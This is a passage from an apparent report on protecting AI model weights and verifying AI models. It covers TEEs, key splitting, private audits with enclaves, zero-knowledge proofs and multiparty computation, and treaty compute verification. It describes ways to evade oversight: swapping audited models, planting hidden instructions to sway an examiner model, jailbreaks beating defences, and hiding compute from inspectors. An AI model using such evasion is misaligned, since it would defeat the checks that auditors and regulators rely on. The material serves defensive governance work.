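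Changing the key doesn't protect encrypted weights that somebody has already stolen. The thief can keep the file for years and wait for the old key to leak or for someone to break the encryption, so even encrypted copies need some protection.

### Insiders, criminals and states

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 ways of stealing a model, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level for each group.

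Level 3 covers organised criminals and insiders. *AI Integrity* (2026), which adapts the levels to protect models from tampering, describes Level 4 as a defence against the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, including many foreign intelligence agencies. Level 5 covers operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

Two newer documents turn parts of this scheme into detailed requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, which RAND expects a company could introduce within 6 to 12 months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls for Level 5, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to plan.

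Key release works well against an insider at the cloud company, who can copy the disks and inspect the memory but finds only encrypted weights. It works less well against an insider at the laboratory, because someone who can edit the broker's policy can in effect give themselves the key. Training also usually takes place outside a TEE, so readable copies may remain in checkpoints and backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a TEE, so that even the laboratory never has a readable copy, or destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version exists. A laboratory that is still studying and retraining its model would probably find either option difficult.

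Criminals often attack from a distance, with stolen passwords and known software flaws. Those who break into the cloud storage get an encrypted file, and those who take over the server still have to get past the TEE. Their best chance is probably a bug in the loader, which has to process messages that an attacker on the same machine can tamper with.

States are much harder to defend against. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at Levels 4 and 5, where it is available, provided that the TEE resists physical attacks, the key originates and stays inside it, and somebody audits the code. The key condition effectively requires running the broker inside the TEE. The physical condition is harder to meet because AMD and Intel don't promise to stop physical attacks, so the laboratory has to rely on guards and locked buildings. According to Help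 Net Security, if a state extracts a chip's signing key anyway, the broker can't distinguish the stolen key from an authorised one.

RAND also warns against judging a state's ability to carry out an attack by the attack's price. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. RAND adds that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. Such a government could send its own officers into the data centre.

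### Splitting the key among custodians

A laboratory can apply the idea behind secure multiparty computation to only the key that decrypts the weights. Splitting this key into shares takes much less computation than running the model on shares.

Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three custodians should be able to rebuild it. As before, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The laboratory picks a random number, here 10, and adds it to 42 once for the first custodian, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 52, 62 and 72. The first two custodians' shares differ by 10, so they subtract 10 from 52 and get 42. The first custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because a share of 52 could come from a key of 42 and a random number of 10, a key of 41 and a random number of 11, or any other key with a suitable random number. Adi Shamir published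 this method in 1979.

If each custodian independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing their share to a thief, the chance that a thief gets two or more of the three shares is 2.8 per cent. Requiring all three would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. But if each custodian is also unreachable 10 per cent of the time, the laboratory would be unable to start a server 27 per cent of the time, up from 2.8 per cent.

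Splitting a key takes very little computation. A share of a typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes, and a custodian only has to send it when a server starts. By contrast, running a large model entirely on shares can use more than a terabyte of key material for a single token.

The lower-overhead version protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run the model, two custodians send their shares of the key to the TEE, which rebuilds the key and decrypts all the weights. From then on, anyone who breaks the TEE can read the whole model, however many custodians there are.

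The custodians also have to decide when to send their shares. If they all rely on an attestation from the same chip vendor, one forged attestation will deceive them all. It would be better for them to apply different tests, so that one might accept only machines in a particular guarded building and another might want to speak to two named people at the laboratory. Anthropic was exploring a related idea, in which other parties check the trusted code themselves and run independent key servers.

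### Protecting only some of the layers

Some devices have a processor with a TEE but a GPU without one. Running the whole model on the processor would be slow, so a few designs put only the most sensitive parts in the TEE and run the rest on the GPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) tested this on a desktop computer with a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers.

Generating 50 tokens took 2.87 seconds on the unprotected GPU, 27.68 seconds entirely inside the TEE, and 5.92 seconds with the work divided between them. Dividing the work was nearly five times as fast as using the TEE alone, but took about twice as long as using the GPU alone. On a data-centre GPU with built-in protection, protecting the whole model usually slows it down much less than this twofold slowdown, so dividing the work makes most sense on phones and personal computers.

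It is less clear what stays exposed, because the paper's abstract and its table of components conflict. In the abstract, the TEE computes the nonlinear functions and sends encrypted matrix products to the GPU. In the table, the TEE handles the main matrix products and any LoRA adapters, while the GPU handles the nonlinear functions, the additions between layers and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

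The difference matters because the system hides numbers from the GPU by adding random masks to them, which works for multiplication but not for nonlinear functions. One such function replaces negative numbers with zero. If the secret value is −6 and the mask is 50, the GPU receives 44 and returns 44. Subtracting the mask gives −6, but the right answer is 0. A GPU that computes such functions therefore needs the unmasked numbers. An attacker who could watch those numbers enter and leave a hidden matrix might solve for its weights, as a user of Maverick could. A matrix with 4,096 inputs would take about 4,096 suitable observations, which a few long conversations could supply.

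Nayan and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who has an ordinary user's access to the device and can't break the TEE. A determined owner of the device could do considerably more.

### What the approved program sends out

Key release determines which program receives the weights, but it doesn't ensure that the program is safe. Siddique points out that if an approved program has an export function, attestation doesn't remove it. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation have the same limit. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program ran correctly even if that program prints its own weights, and servers that jointly run such a program will print them.

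The main defence is reading the code. Anthropic suggests that its loader could also limit how fast data leaves the server. At 1 MB a second, sending out a 1 TB model would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice. A malicious program could try to hide the weights in its answers instead, for example in its choice between two equally likely words, but that would be even slower.

Such a limit doesn't stop someone from copying what the model does, because text is much smaller than weights. A billion tokens of answers come to about 4 GB, which would pass through the same connection in little more than an hour. In distillation, a rival trains its own model to imitate these answers. The rival doesn't need the key, and each of its requests can look like an ordinary customer's.

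Providers can make a model harder to imitate by adding some randomness to the scores they return. When Nayan and colleagues combined this with their divided system, the imitation still agreed with the original on 56.4 per cent of tokens. A rival might also learn how the laboratory trained its model and repeat the work. RAND lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge in a later report, and considers it harder to protect than weights because it is spread across so many people and documents.

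In July 2026, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that US officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can work together against theft and distillation.

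## Outside audits of a secret model

The laboratory has good reason to keep its weights secret from an auditor, because a thief could steal them from the auditor. The auditor has equally good reason to keep its 500 questions secret from the laboratory. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this two-sided protection "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

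Governments also want evidence about secret models. Zhou and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a government agreement to research private evaluations with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such evaluations.

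### The audit in an attested enclave

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor writes a test program and a set of questions and agrees both with the regulator. A TEE then starts and publishes an attestation of its software together with a fresh public key. The laboratory uses this key to encrypt its model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the program and the questions. Software inside the TEE hashes everything it receives, runs the auditor's program against the model and releases a single result, $R$. In simplified form, the chip signs

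$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(m,\ H(M),\ H(P),\ H(Q),\ R\big),$$

where $k$ is the signing key, $m$ the measurement of the TEE's own software, $M$ the model, $P$ the program and $Q$ the questions. The signed record goes into a public log.

The laboratory lets the auditor's program run next to its weights without ever reading the code, so a malicious auditor could write a program that copies the weights into its output. The main protection is that each run returns only one result. A score between 0 and 500 carries at most nine bits of information, so copying out 8 billion weights of 4 bits each would take more than 3.5 billion runs. The program also runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it can't alter the rest of the software.

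The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, on an ordinary processor in Amazon's cloud. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. Compression lowered the general-knowledge score but made little difference to the toxicity result. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4 per cent of cases inside the TEE, compared with 2.6 per cent for the full model on a GPU.

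| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the audit inside the TEE costs about 48 times as much as inference on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price on a processor without a TEE. The difference hardly matters for a test of this size. If each of the 500 answers is 200 tokens long, the TEE takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80, while the GPU takes eight minutes and costs 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with their own protection might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. This now looks pessimistic, given the small slowdowns others have since measured on such GPUs.

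Anyone who trusts the chip vendor can check the audit log a year later. But someone who hasn't seen the test questions can learn only that a fixed set of questions produced the score, and must rely on the regulator's view that the questions were good.

### Pilots with real laboratories

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, the institute hosted a data set called CAMEL-bio, and the test ran on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cites OpenMined's work with Anthropic and the institute as a sign that private audits are within reach. However, an open-source model has no secret weights, so the pilot couldn't show whether a laboratory would trust the system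 with a model it wanted to keep secret.

In an August 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind worked with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, the audit organisation AVERI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, to test a Gemini Flash Lite model. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, MLCommons and the Singapore institute supplied prompts that they had kept private, so both sides had confidential material to protect. However, Flash Lite models are among the smaller ones in Google's range, and a company might be more cautious with its largest model.

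### The audit with a proof of the score

Researchers could prove test scores for small models before they could prove the answers of large ones. A 2021 system called zkCNN proved the accuracy of image-recognition networks. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zk-SNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for machine learning models more generally. A zk-SNARK is a kind of short zero-knowledge proof.

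Today the laboratory could use a system such as FlashProve to prove that its model produced each of the 500 answers. If the auditor is allowed to read the answers, it can mark them itself, and the score needs no further proof. But a correct answer about a pathogen may be too dangerous to share. If the answers must stay secret, the proof also has to show that they were marked correctly.

For multiple-choice questions, this takes very little extra work. Number the options, and let $d$ be the model's choice minus the correct one. The prover supplies a mark $b$ and a helper number $z$, and shows that

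$$b=1-dz\qquad\text{and}\qquad bd=0.$$

If the model's answer is right, $d$ is 0 and the first equation makes the mark 1. If the answer is wrong, the second equation makes the mark 0. For example, if $d$ is 2 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, the prover can choose $z=51$, because $2\times51=102$, which leaves a remainder of 1. Adding the 500 marks gives the score. Free-text answers are harder. If a second model marks them, the proof also has to cover everything that model computes.

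In October 2026 Liang and colleagues proposed a different kind of score in their system zkLLMPoT, which measures how well the model predicts a text that the auditor chooses. The order of the steps matters:

1. The auditor fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The laboratory commits to its weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them.
4. The laboratory computes the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.

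The laboratory can't adjust its model to the test, because it has to commit before it sees the texts. The standard score is the loss,

$$L=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss on them is about 2.08. If it had been certain of both, the loss would be zero.

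The auditor in the running case could send correct answers to its pathogen questions and check how much probability the model assigns to them. This might reveal knowledge that would not appear in the responses of a model trained to refuse. But it would be hard to decide what score is worrying. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, and they acknowledge that each new task needs its own calibration.

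Zhou and colleagues also suggest treating a low loss on a particular document as a sign that the model memorised it. The regulator could use this to test the laboratory's claim that it left certain papers out of training, but the evidence would be weak, because a large evaluation they cite found such tests barely better than guessing for data from a model's main training run.

Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 GPU for a text of 512 tokens and a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. With 13 billion weights, it takes 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 MiB. The laboratory also commits to each model once, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models.

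Liang and colleagues did not time complete proofs. They timed operations such as softmax and matrix multiplication separately, on made-up data of the right dimensions, and added up the results. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. Even if the totals are right, 500 texts would take 18 hours for the 13-billion-weight model. FlashProve could handle 500 texts of twice the length in under 80 minutes for a model with 400 billion weights, though on a newer GPU. zkLLMPoT is therefore more useful for its order of steps than for its speed.

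The laboratory reads every question because it makes the proof itself. Anyone who checks a zkLLMPoT proof also needs the questions, because they are part of the statement being proved. If the auditor wants the public to be able to check the score, it has to publish its test.

The laboratory could also read the questions, expect a bad result and never produce the proof. The auditor should therefore publish the commitment before sending the questions, so that everyone can see when a proof is missing.

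### The audit under secure multiparty computation

The laboratory could instead split its weights into shares, and the auditor could do the same with its questions and answer key. Working on these shares, the servers compute the model's answers, compare them with the key, add up the marks and reveal only the total. If the servers don't collude, only the laboratory sees the weights, only the auditor sees the questions, and nobody sees the model's answers.

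Secure multiparty computation offers the best secrecy in theory, but it requires too much computation and key material to be practical for most audits. The protocol also needs protection against servers that alter the result, and a check that the laboratory entered the weights it had committed to.

The regulator can't verify the score afterwards, but it could run one server in a three-server design, with the laboratory and the auditor running the other two. It would then take part in the computation and wouldn't have to rely entirely on the auditor's report. However, any two of the three could rebuild all the secrets. The laboratory would have to trust the auditor and the regulator not to pool their shares, and the auditor would have to trust the regulator not to help the laboratory.

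| Method | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who sees the weights | Who can check the score later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested enclave | Auditor and regulator | Nobody | Laboratory | Anyone who trusts the chip vendor |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLMPoT) | Auditor, laboratory and anyone who checks | Laboratory | Laboratory | Anyone with the questions |
| Secure multiparty computation | Auditor | Nobody | Laboratory | Only those who took part |

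The enclave entries assume that nobody breaks the TEE, and the secure multiparty computation entries assume that the servers do not combine their shares.

### Comparing the evidence

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, in which an auditor examines one result at a time and may want to check the evidence again months later. For a constant stream of requests, it recommends TEEs or proofs of a random sample of them. Its main example is a bank that has to show that an approved model produced its credit scores.

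The bank owns both the model and the customers' data, so it can make the proof without revealing either. That is probably why the paper's comparison lists confidential inputs as an advantage of zero-knowledge proofs. This would be misleading for the auditor's questions, which must be hidden from the prover, because a zero-knowledge proof hides inputs only from the verifier.

The paper tested only very small models, the largest with 3.5 million parameters, so it is more useful for understanding trust than for estimating the computing a language model would need. Proving one result from a model with 110 parameters took 594 milliseconds, over 100,000 times as long as computing it. Proving only one result in 1,000 reduced the average time to 1.49 milliseconds. At the same sampling rate, a second small model appeared to run 28 per cent faster than with no checking, but the test had only 300 inputs,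 so probably none was selected for proof.

In a November 2026 review of 50 defences for AI services, Zhou and colleagues found that customers and application developers can adopt 20 without the provider's help. Twenty of the 50 defences are aimed at a dishonest or prying provider, and only six of these work without its cooperation. Five of those six disguise or withhold parts of the customer's prompt.

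Model equality testing compares a service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model. The 2024 paper that introduced the method tested 31 commercial services offering open Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Outsiders have no reference copy of a secret model, so they can only check whether the service has changed since they last sampled it.

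An auditor therefore can't impose any of the three private audits on an unwilling laboratory. A regulator might be able to impose one by refusing to accept a score without evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and regulations and report that none requires that customers be able to verify which model answered them.

### From the audited model to the deployed one

In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI laboratory could cheat more simply, by passing the audit with one model and serving customers another. Ruling this out requires the commitment in the audit record to match the commitment to the model that customers use.

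In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the service also runs in a TEE. At startup it fetches the audit record from the public log, and it stops if the hash of the model it receives doesn't match the one in the record. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If a model that passed the audit gives a customer usable instructions for making a pathogen, the customer can take the signed answer to the regulator as evidence that the audited model wrote it and that the audit missed something.

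With zero-knowledge proofs, the laboratory can prove both the score and later answers against the same commitment. Proving every answer would take far too many GPUs, so the laboratory would have to prove only a sample. *Show Me You Comply* suggests combining a proof of the model's test result with an attestation of the running service. It also mentions a signed log of every model the service loads.

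Combining methods creates a practical problem because the proof covers weights rounded to whole numbers, while the service usually loads floating-point weights. The two files have different hashes even if the laboratory is honest, so somebody has to show that one came from the other. An attestation like the one that links Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model to the full one could do this.

The measurement has to include the standing instructions and safety filters as well as the weights, because all three affect the answers.

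Every model update changes the commitment and requires a new audit. If the laboratory updates its model monthly, an auditor who uses zkLLMPoT needs 500 new questions each time, or 6,000 a year, because the laboratory has read the old ones. An auditor who uses an enclave can reuse the same 500 questions, but should still limit the number of runs, since the laboratory could submit slightly different models and learn from how the score changes.

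### What a fixed test misses

A person testing the model can adapt to its answers. If the model refuses a direct question about a pathogen, the tester might ask for the same information as part of a short story. A fixed program can try this only if the auditor included it in advance.

A TEE can let an auditor ask follow-up questions over an encrypted channel. The laboratory sees neither the questions nor the answers, the weights stay hidden from the auditor, and the chip can then sign the whole conversation. The laboratory has to accept that more information leaves the TEE than a single score, but a few thousand answers are of little use to someone who wants to copy a large model.

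Inspecting the inside of the model is harder to reconcile with secret weights. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one layer that is 4,096 numbers wide produces about four million intermediate numbers, and someone who collects enough of them can work out weights. The auditor could run an analysis program inside the TEE and release only its conclusion, such as whether a detector found signs that the model recognised it was being tested. This works if the detector already exists, but researchers who are still trying to understand a model need to see the intermediate numbers.

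Some decisions also need human judgement. A marking program may not detect that a mistake in an answer would stop a novice but not an expert, who would correct it at once. A program also cannot decide whether 60 correct answers out of 500 are too many.

The obvious alternative is to give trusted people access. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which government experts look for weaknesses in the companies' systems and help strengthen their safeguards. Such experts can change what they test when they find something odd. But the company has to trust them with its secrets, everyone else has to trust their report, and the company can end the arrangement if it is voluntary.

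The number of experts is also limited. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* argues that routine outside scrutiny will need scalable technical infrastructure and simpler bureaucratic procedures. It seems sensible to have people search for new problems, then add what they find to a private test that runs on every new version of the model.

### An AI model as the trusted third party

An AI model might be able to do some of the experts' work without remembering what it sees. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose that parties who distrust each other give their secrets to a model they all trust. In their simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt and a rule that the model may answer only "first" or "second".

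The laboratory and the auditor could use the same arrangement. They would choose a third model as the examiner and give it access to the secret model and the secret questions. The examiner could ask follow-up questions, judge free-text answers and return only a grade from 1 to 10.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The examiner must keep no memory between uses, the parties must be able to verify what information goes in and out, and the model must be capable and trustworthy. They say these conditions can only partly be met today. The H100 and H200, for example, have no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remains in memory after a job, so the operator might have to switch the power off and on again. The proposal therefore still depends on trusted hardware or a trusted host. It also replaces the mathematical guarantees of cryptography with guarantees they call heuristic.

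The greatest weakness of such an audit is that the laboratory has a strong interest in fooling the examiner model. It could train its own model to write answers that look harmless to this examiner or that contain hidden instructions to give a good grade. Publishing the examiner's weights would let the laboratory practise on its own copy for as long as it likes, but keeping them secret would prevent the parties from fully inspecting the model they are supposed to trust.

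Similar defences have done poorly in tests. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and hidden instructions. Attacks tailored to each defence got past all twelve, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The study didn't test an examiner with secret questions, which would be somewhat harder to attack. Even so, when the laboratory knows which model will do the grading, an examiner's grade is much weaker evidence than a score on a fixed test.

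## Verification across data centres and between states

An audit record describes one model, but an inspector at a data centre wants to know what all of its chips have been doing, including undeclared work. Two states that agree to limit AI development face the same problem on a national scale, and each has a reason to hide some of its work from the other.

### Declared work and everything else

Nuclear inspectors start from declarations, in which a country lists its facilities and materials. Gloria Z applies the same idea to AI. The operator of a data centre declares each workload, for example that a server used model M to produce outputs Y from inputs X at a certain time, with hashes in place of the raw data. The verifier must then establish that the declarations are accurate and complete, and that the declared work follows the rules.

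Attestations, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation can all help check that an operator's declarations are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules, but they provide evidence only about work the operator chose to declare. If the operator runs a banned model in a second confidential virtual machine, every attestation and proof about the declared model stays valid.

Checking declared workloads does not establish coverage, the share of all computing in a facility or country that those workloads account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into undeclared work in known data centres and undeclared data centres. It points out that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose whatever is easiest to evade. Even a proof for every declared model output would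 therefore not reveal work done in an undeclared data centre.

### One per cent of 10,000 GPUs

Gloria Z's essay, which the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, shows how little undeclared computing it takes to break a rule. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the operator hides 1 per cent of this capacity. A treaty that MIRI has proposed includes a "strict threshold" of $10^{24}$ operations. The hidden share reaches it in

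$$\frac{10^{24}}{10{,}000\times0.01\times10^{15}}=10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 116 days, a little under four months.

This assumes that the hidden GPUs run at their full rated speed. Baker and colleagues estimate that developers commonly achieve around half that speed in training, which would double the time to nearly eight months. However, the share an operator needs to hide shrinks as data centres grow. With 100,000 GPUs, hiding 0.1 per cent is enough, so a verifier who has accounted for 99 per cent of the computing may still have missed ten times the amount needed for a violation.

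A hundred GPUs is also far fewer than many proposals are meant to cover. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months, and they expect that smaller jobs could be hidden within the error of physical measurements. Enforcing a limit of $10^{24}$ operations would therefore require more precision than their methods offer.

### Counting chips and operations

Coverage starts with knowing how many chips exist and where they are. A register can list each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors can check a random sample of the entries. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to register, but those sold before the register began are harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests using infrared cameras to detect heat from undeclared data centres, though Baker and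 colleagues warn that a state could put a data centre underwater or disguise it as something else.

For the chips it knows about, the verifier can do some bookkeeping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could apply to their customers, using allocation logs and bills:

$$\text{operations}=\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{active seconds}\times\text{number of chips}.$$

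A chip's utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves, helps to estimate how many operations it performed. If the declared workloads need far fewer operations than the chips performed, the operator has to explain the rest. This comparison depends on honest records. A customer can also stay under a limit by spreading work over several cloud companies, unless those companies share information.

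Utilisation is also hard to estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. If the verifier assumes that the declared work ran at 50 per cent of peak speed, but the operator's engineers have secretly reached 55, the work takes only 91 per cent of the reported time. That leaves 9 per cent of the chip-hours free, nine times the hidden share in Gloria Z's example. If the verifier assumes 60 per cent to be cautious, an honest operator with less efficient software won't be able to account for all of its chip-hours.

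### Power, traffic and memory

Electricity meters that both sides have inspected are harder to falsify than a log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs trained on measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Power use alone doesn't distinguish training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. The 95 per cent figure also comes from ordinary jobs on an MIT system, whose users presumably weren't trying to disguise anything. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is closer to the problem of detecting disguised training. It uses measurements of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 and cites a set of recordings in which training is hidden inside work declared as model serving.

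The verifier can also monitor the data centre's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on every link to the outside world that hashes and timestamps all traffic. A secure cluster that the verifier trusts can later compare these hashes with the original data, without showing the data to the verifier. This makes it harder to send out the results of secret work but doesn't prevent the work itself, so an operator could still train a hidden model and keep it inside the building.

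Taps on the links between machines inside the data centre would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The taps would therefore have to either record only random samples or process the data immediately.

Gloria Z also describes memory challenges, in which the verifier asks a GPU for a quick calculation that requires particular data, such as the weights of the declared model. If the challenge involves 60 GB of weights, a GPU that reads its own memory at 3,000 GB a second can go through them in 0.02 seconds. If the operator has replaced them with another model, reloading them over a connection that carries 60 GB a second takes a full second, and the late reply exposes the switch. The verifier could also have the GPU fill its spare memory with random numbers and test those, leaving no room for a second model. The operator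 could still swap models between challenges, so the challenges have to be frequent and unpredictable.

Finally, the verifier can pick declared jobs at random and rerun them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that rerunning a job on modern serving software reproduces the original output bit for bit if the verifier knows the relevant conditions, including how many requests the GPU was handling at once. Recording that number adds one integer each time the model runs. If the result holds across the hardware that large services use, the verifier could demand an exact match, leaving no margin of error for a cheat to exploit. Rerunning a job confirms only that job, so the verifier still needs the meters and the register to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done.

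### Random inspections of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs by inspecting a small number of chips. At random times, each chip's firmware saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of that copy. The operator keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and the intermediate weights. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the operator has to produce the record of the run it came from, and part of the run is repeated to check that the record is genuine.

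A large training run leaves traces on many chips, and inspectors need to find a trace on only one to detect the run. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about $1.3\times10^{26}$ operations occupies 4,030 of them for a year. If each of those 4,030 chips saves its weights every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of them will have saved weights in any given month. The chance that inspecting one random chip reveals the run is $0.0403\times0.95$, or 3.8 per cent, so 60 inspections over the year would detect it about 90 per cent of the time.

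Smaller runs require many more inspections. Shavit's formula gives about 24,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3's among the same 100,000 chips. For a run of $10^{24}$ operations among 10,000 GPUs in Gloria Z's data centre, it gives roughly 760 a year. The formula also covers only runs that go on to reach twice the limit, since a copy saved before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation.

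Shavit estimates that catching runs of $10^{25}$ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

In this design, attestation shows that the approved firmware was running, but Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat attestation, so inspectors also look for physical damage. The cryptography consists mainly of hashes, because in 2023 zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation were far too inefficient for large training runs. An unsolved problem is that the firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling and similar work. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from monitoring, and a state could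 try to train models secretly on those.

### Six layers and a guard beside the chip

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a treaty doesn't depend on any single method. The layers are security features in the AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each should eventually be able to detect violations without the others. The technical layers also make the human ones more useful, since a state that tampers with chips or meters needs more people to help, and any of them might reveal it.

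Attestation is part of the layer inside the chips, and Baker and colleagues show how it could help with coverage. Ordinary attestation covers only one virtual machine. In their design, the chip can run only approved system software. That software controls everything else on the chip, signs a certificate for every workload and keeps a count that the operator can't reset. If the chip has signed 812 certificates and the operator hands over 811, the inspector knows that one is missing. This would close the gap left by the second virtual machine, as long as the chip resists tampering.

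In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a separate device to each AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the device's two main parts, a small processor that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure around the hardware. The design is open source because rival states may have no institution that they would all allow to inspect their AI programmes closely.

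This device would do the job that attestation does in a commercial TEE, but it could also support commitments about what a chip will do in future. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. A device that can block the chip might be able to show that the chip won't do something next month, which a zero-knowledge proof can't do. Whoever controls the blocking mechanism could also abuse it to switch off a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

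### When a state owns the building

A state is a more dangerous prover than a company. It owns the building and employs the guards, it can spend months taking a chip apart, and it may be able to give orders to the chip's vendor.

This weakens trust in the chip vendor most. If the vendor is based in the state under inspection, that state's government could order it to help forge attestations. If the vendor is based in the verifier's country, the state under inspection has to worry that the chips contain a hidden function for stealing its model weights.

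Existing chips have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be patched, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Zero-knowledge proofs are as sound between states as in other settings, and the verifier can check them in its own country. The weights also stay in the country that owns them, which matters more when the verifier is a foreign government. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* considers a state that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Under its scheme, the verifier chooses declared computations after they have run and either reruns them on its own hardware or asks for a zero-knowledge proof. But a state that owns the data centre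 can still run any computation on chips it has not disclosed.

Rivalry between states partly helps secure multiparty computation, because two hostile states that each run one server are unlikely to collude. But either might well falsify the result, so they would need one of the few protocols that protect against malicious parties. Das and colleagues also note that interactive protocols slow down severely over long links. If a message between two distant capitals takes 200 milliseconds, the delay for the 32-layer model in the earlier example would be more than three minutes per token instead of one.

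Smaller joint computations would still be practical. The two states could together generate the random numbers that decide which chips to inspect, so that neither could steer the choice. They could also compare their chip registers to find serial numbers that appear in both, without revealing the other entries.

### Open designs and the unseen factory

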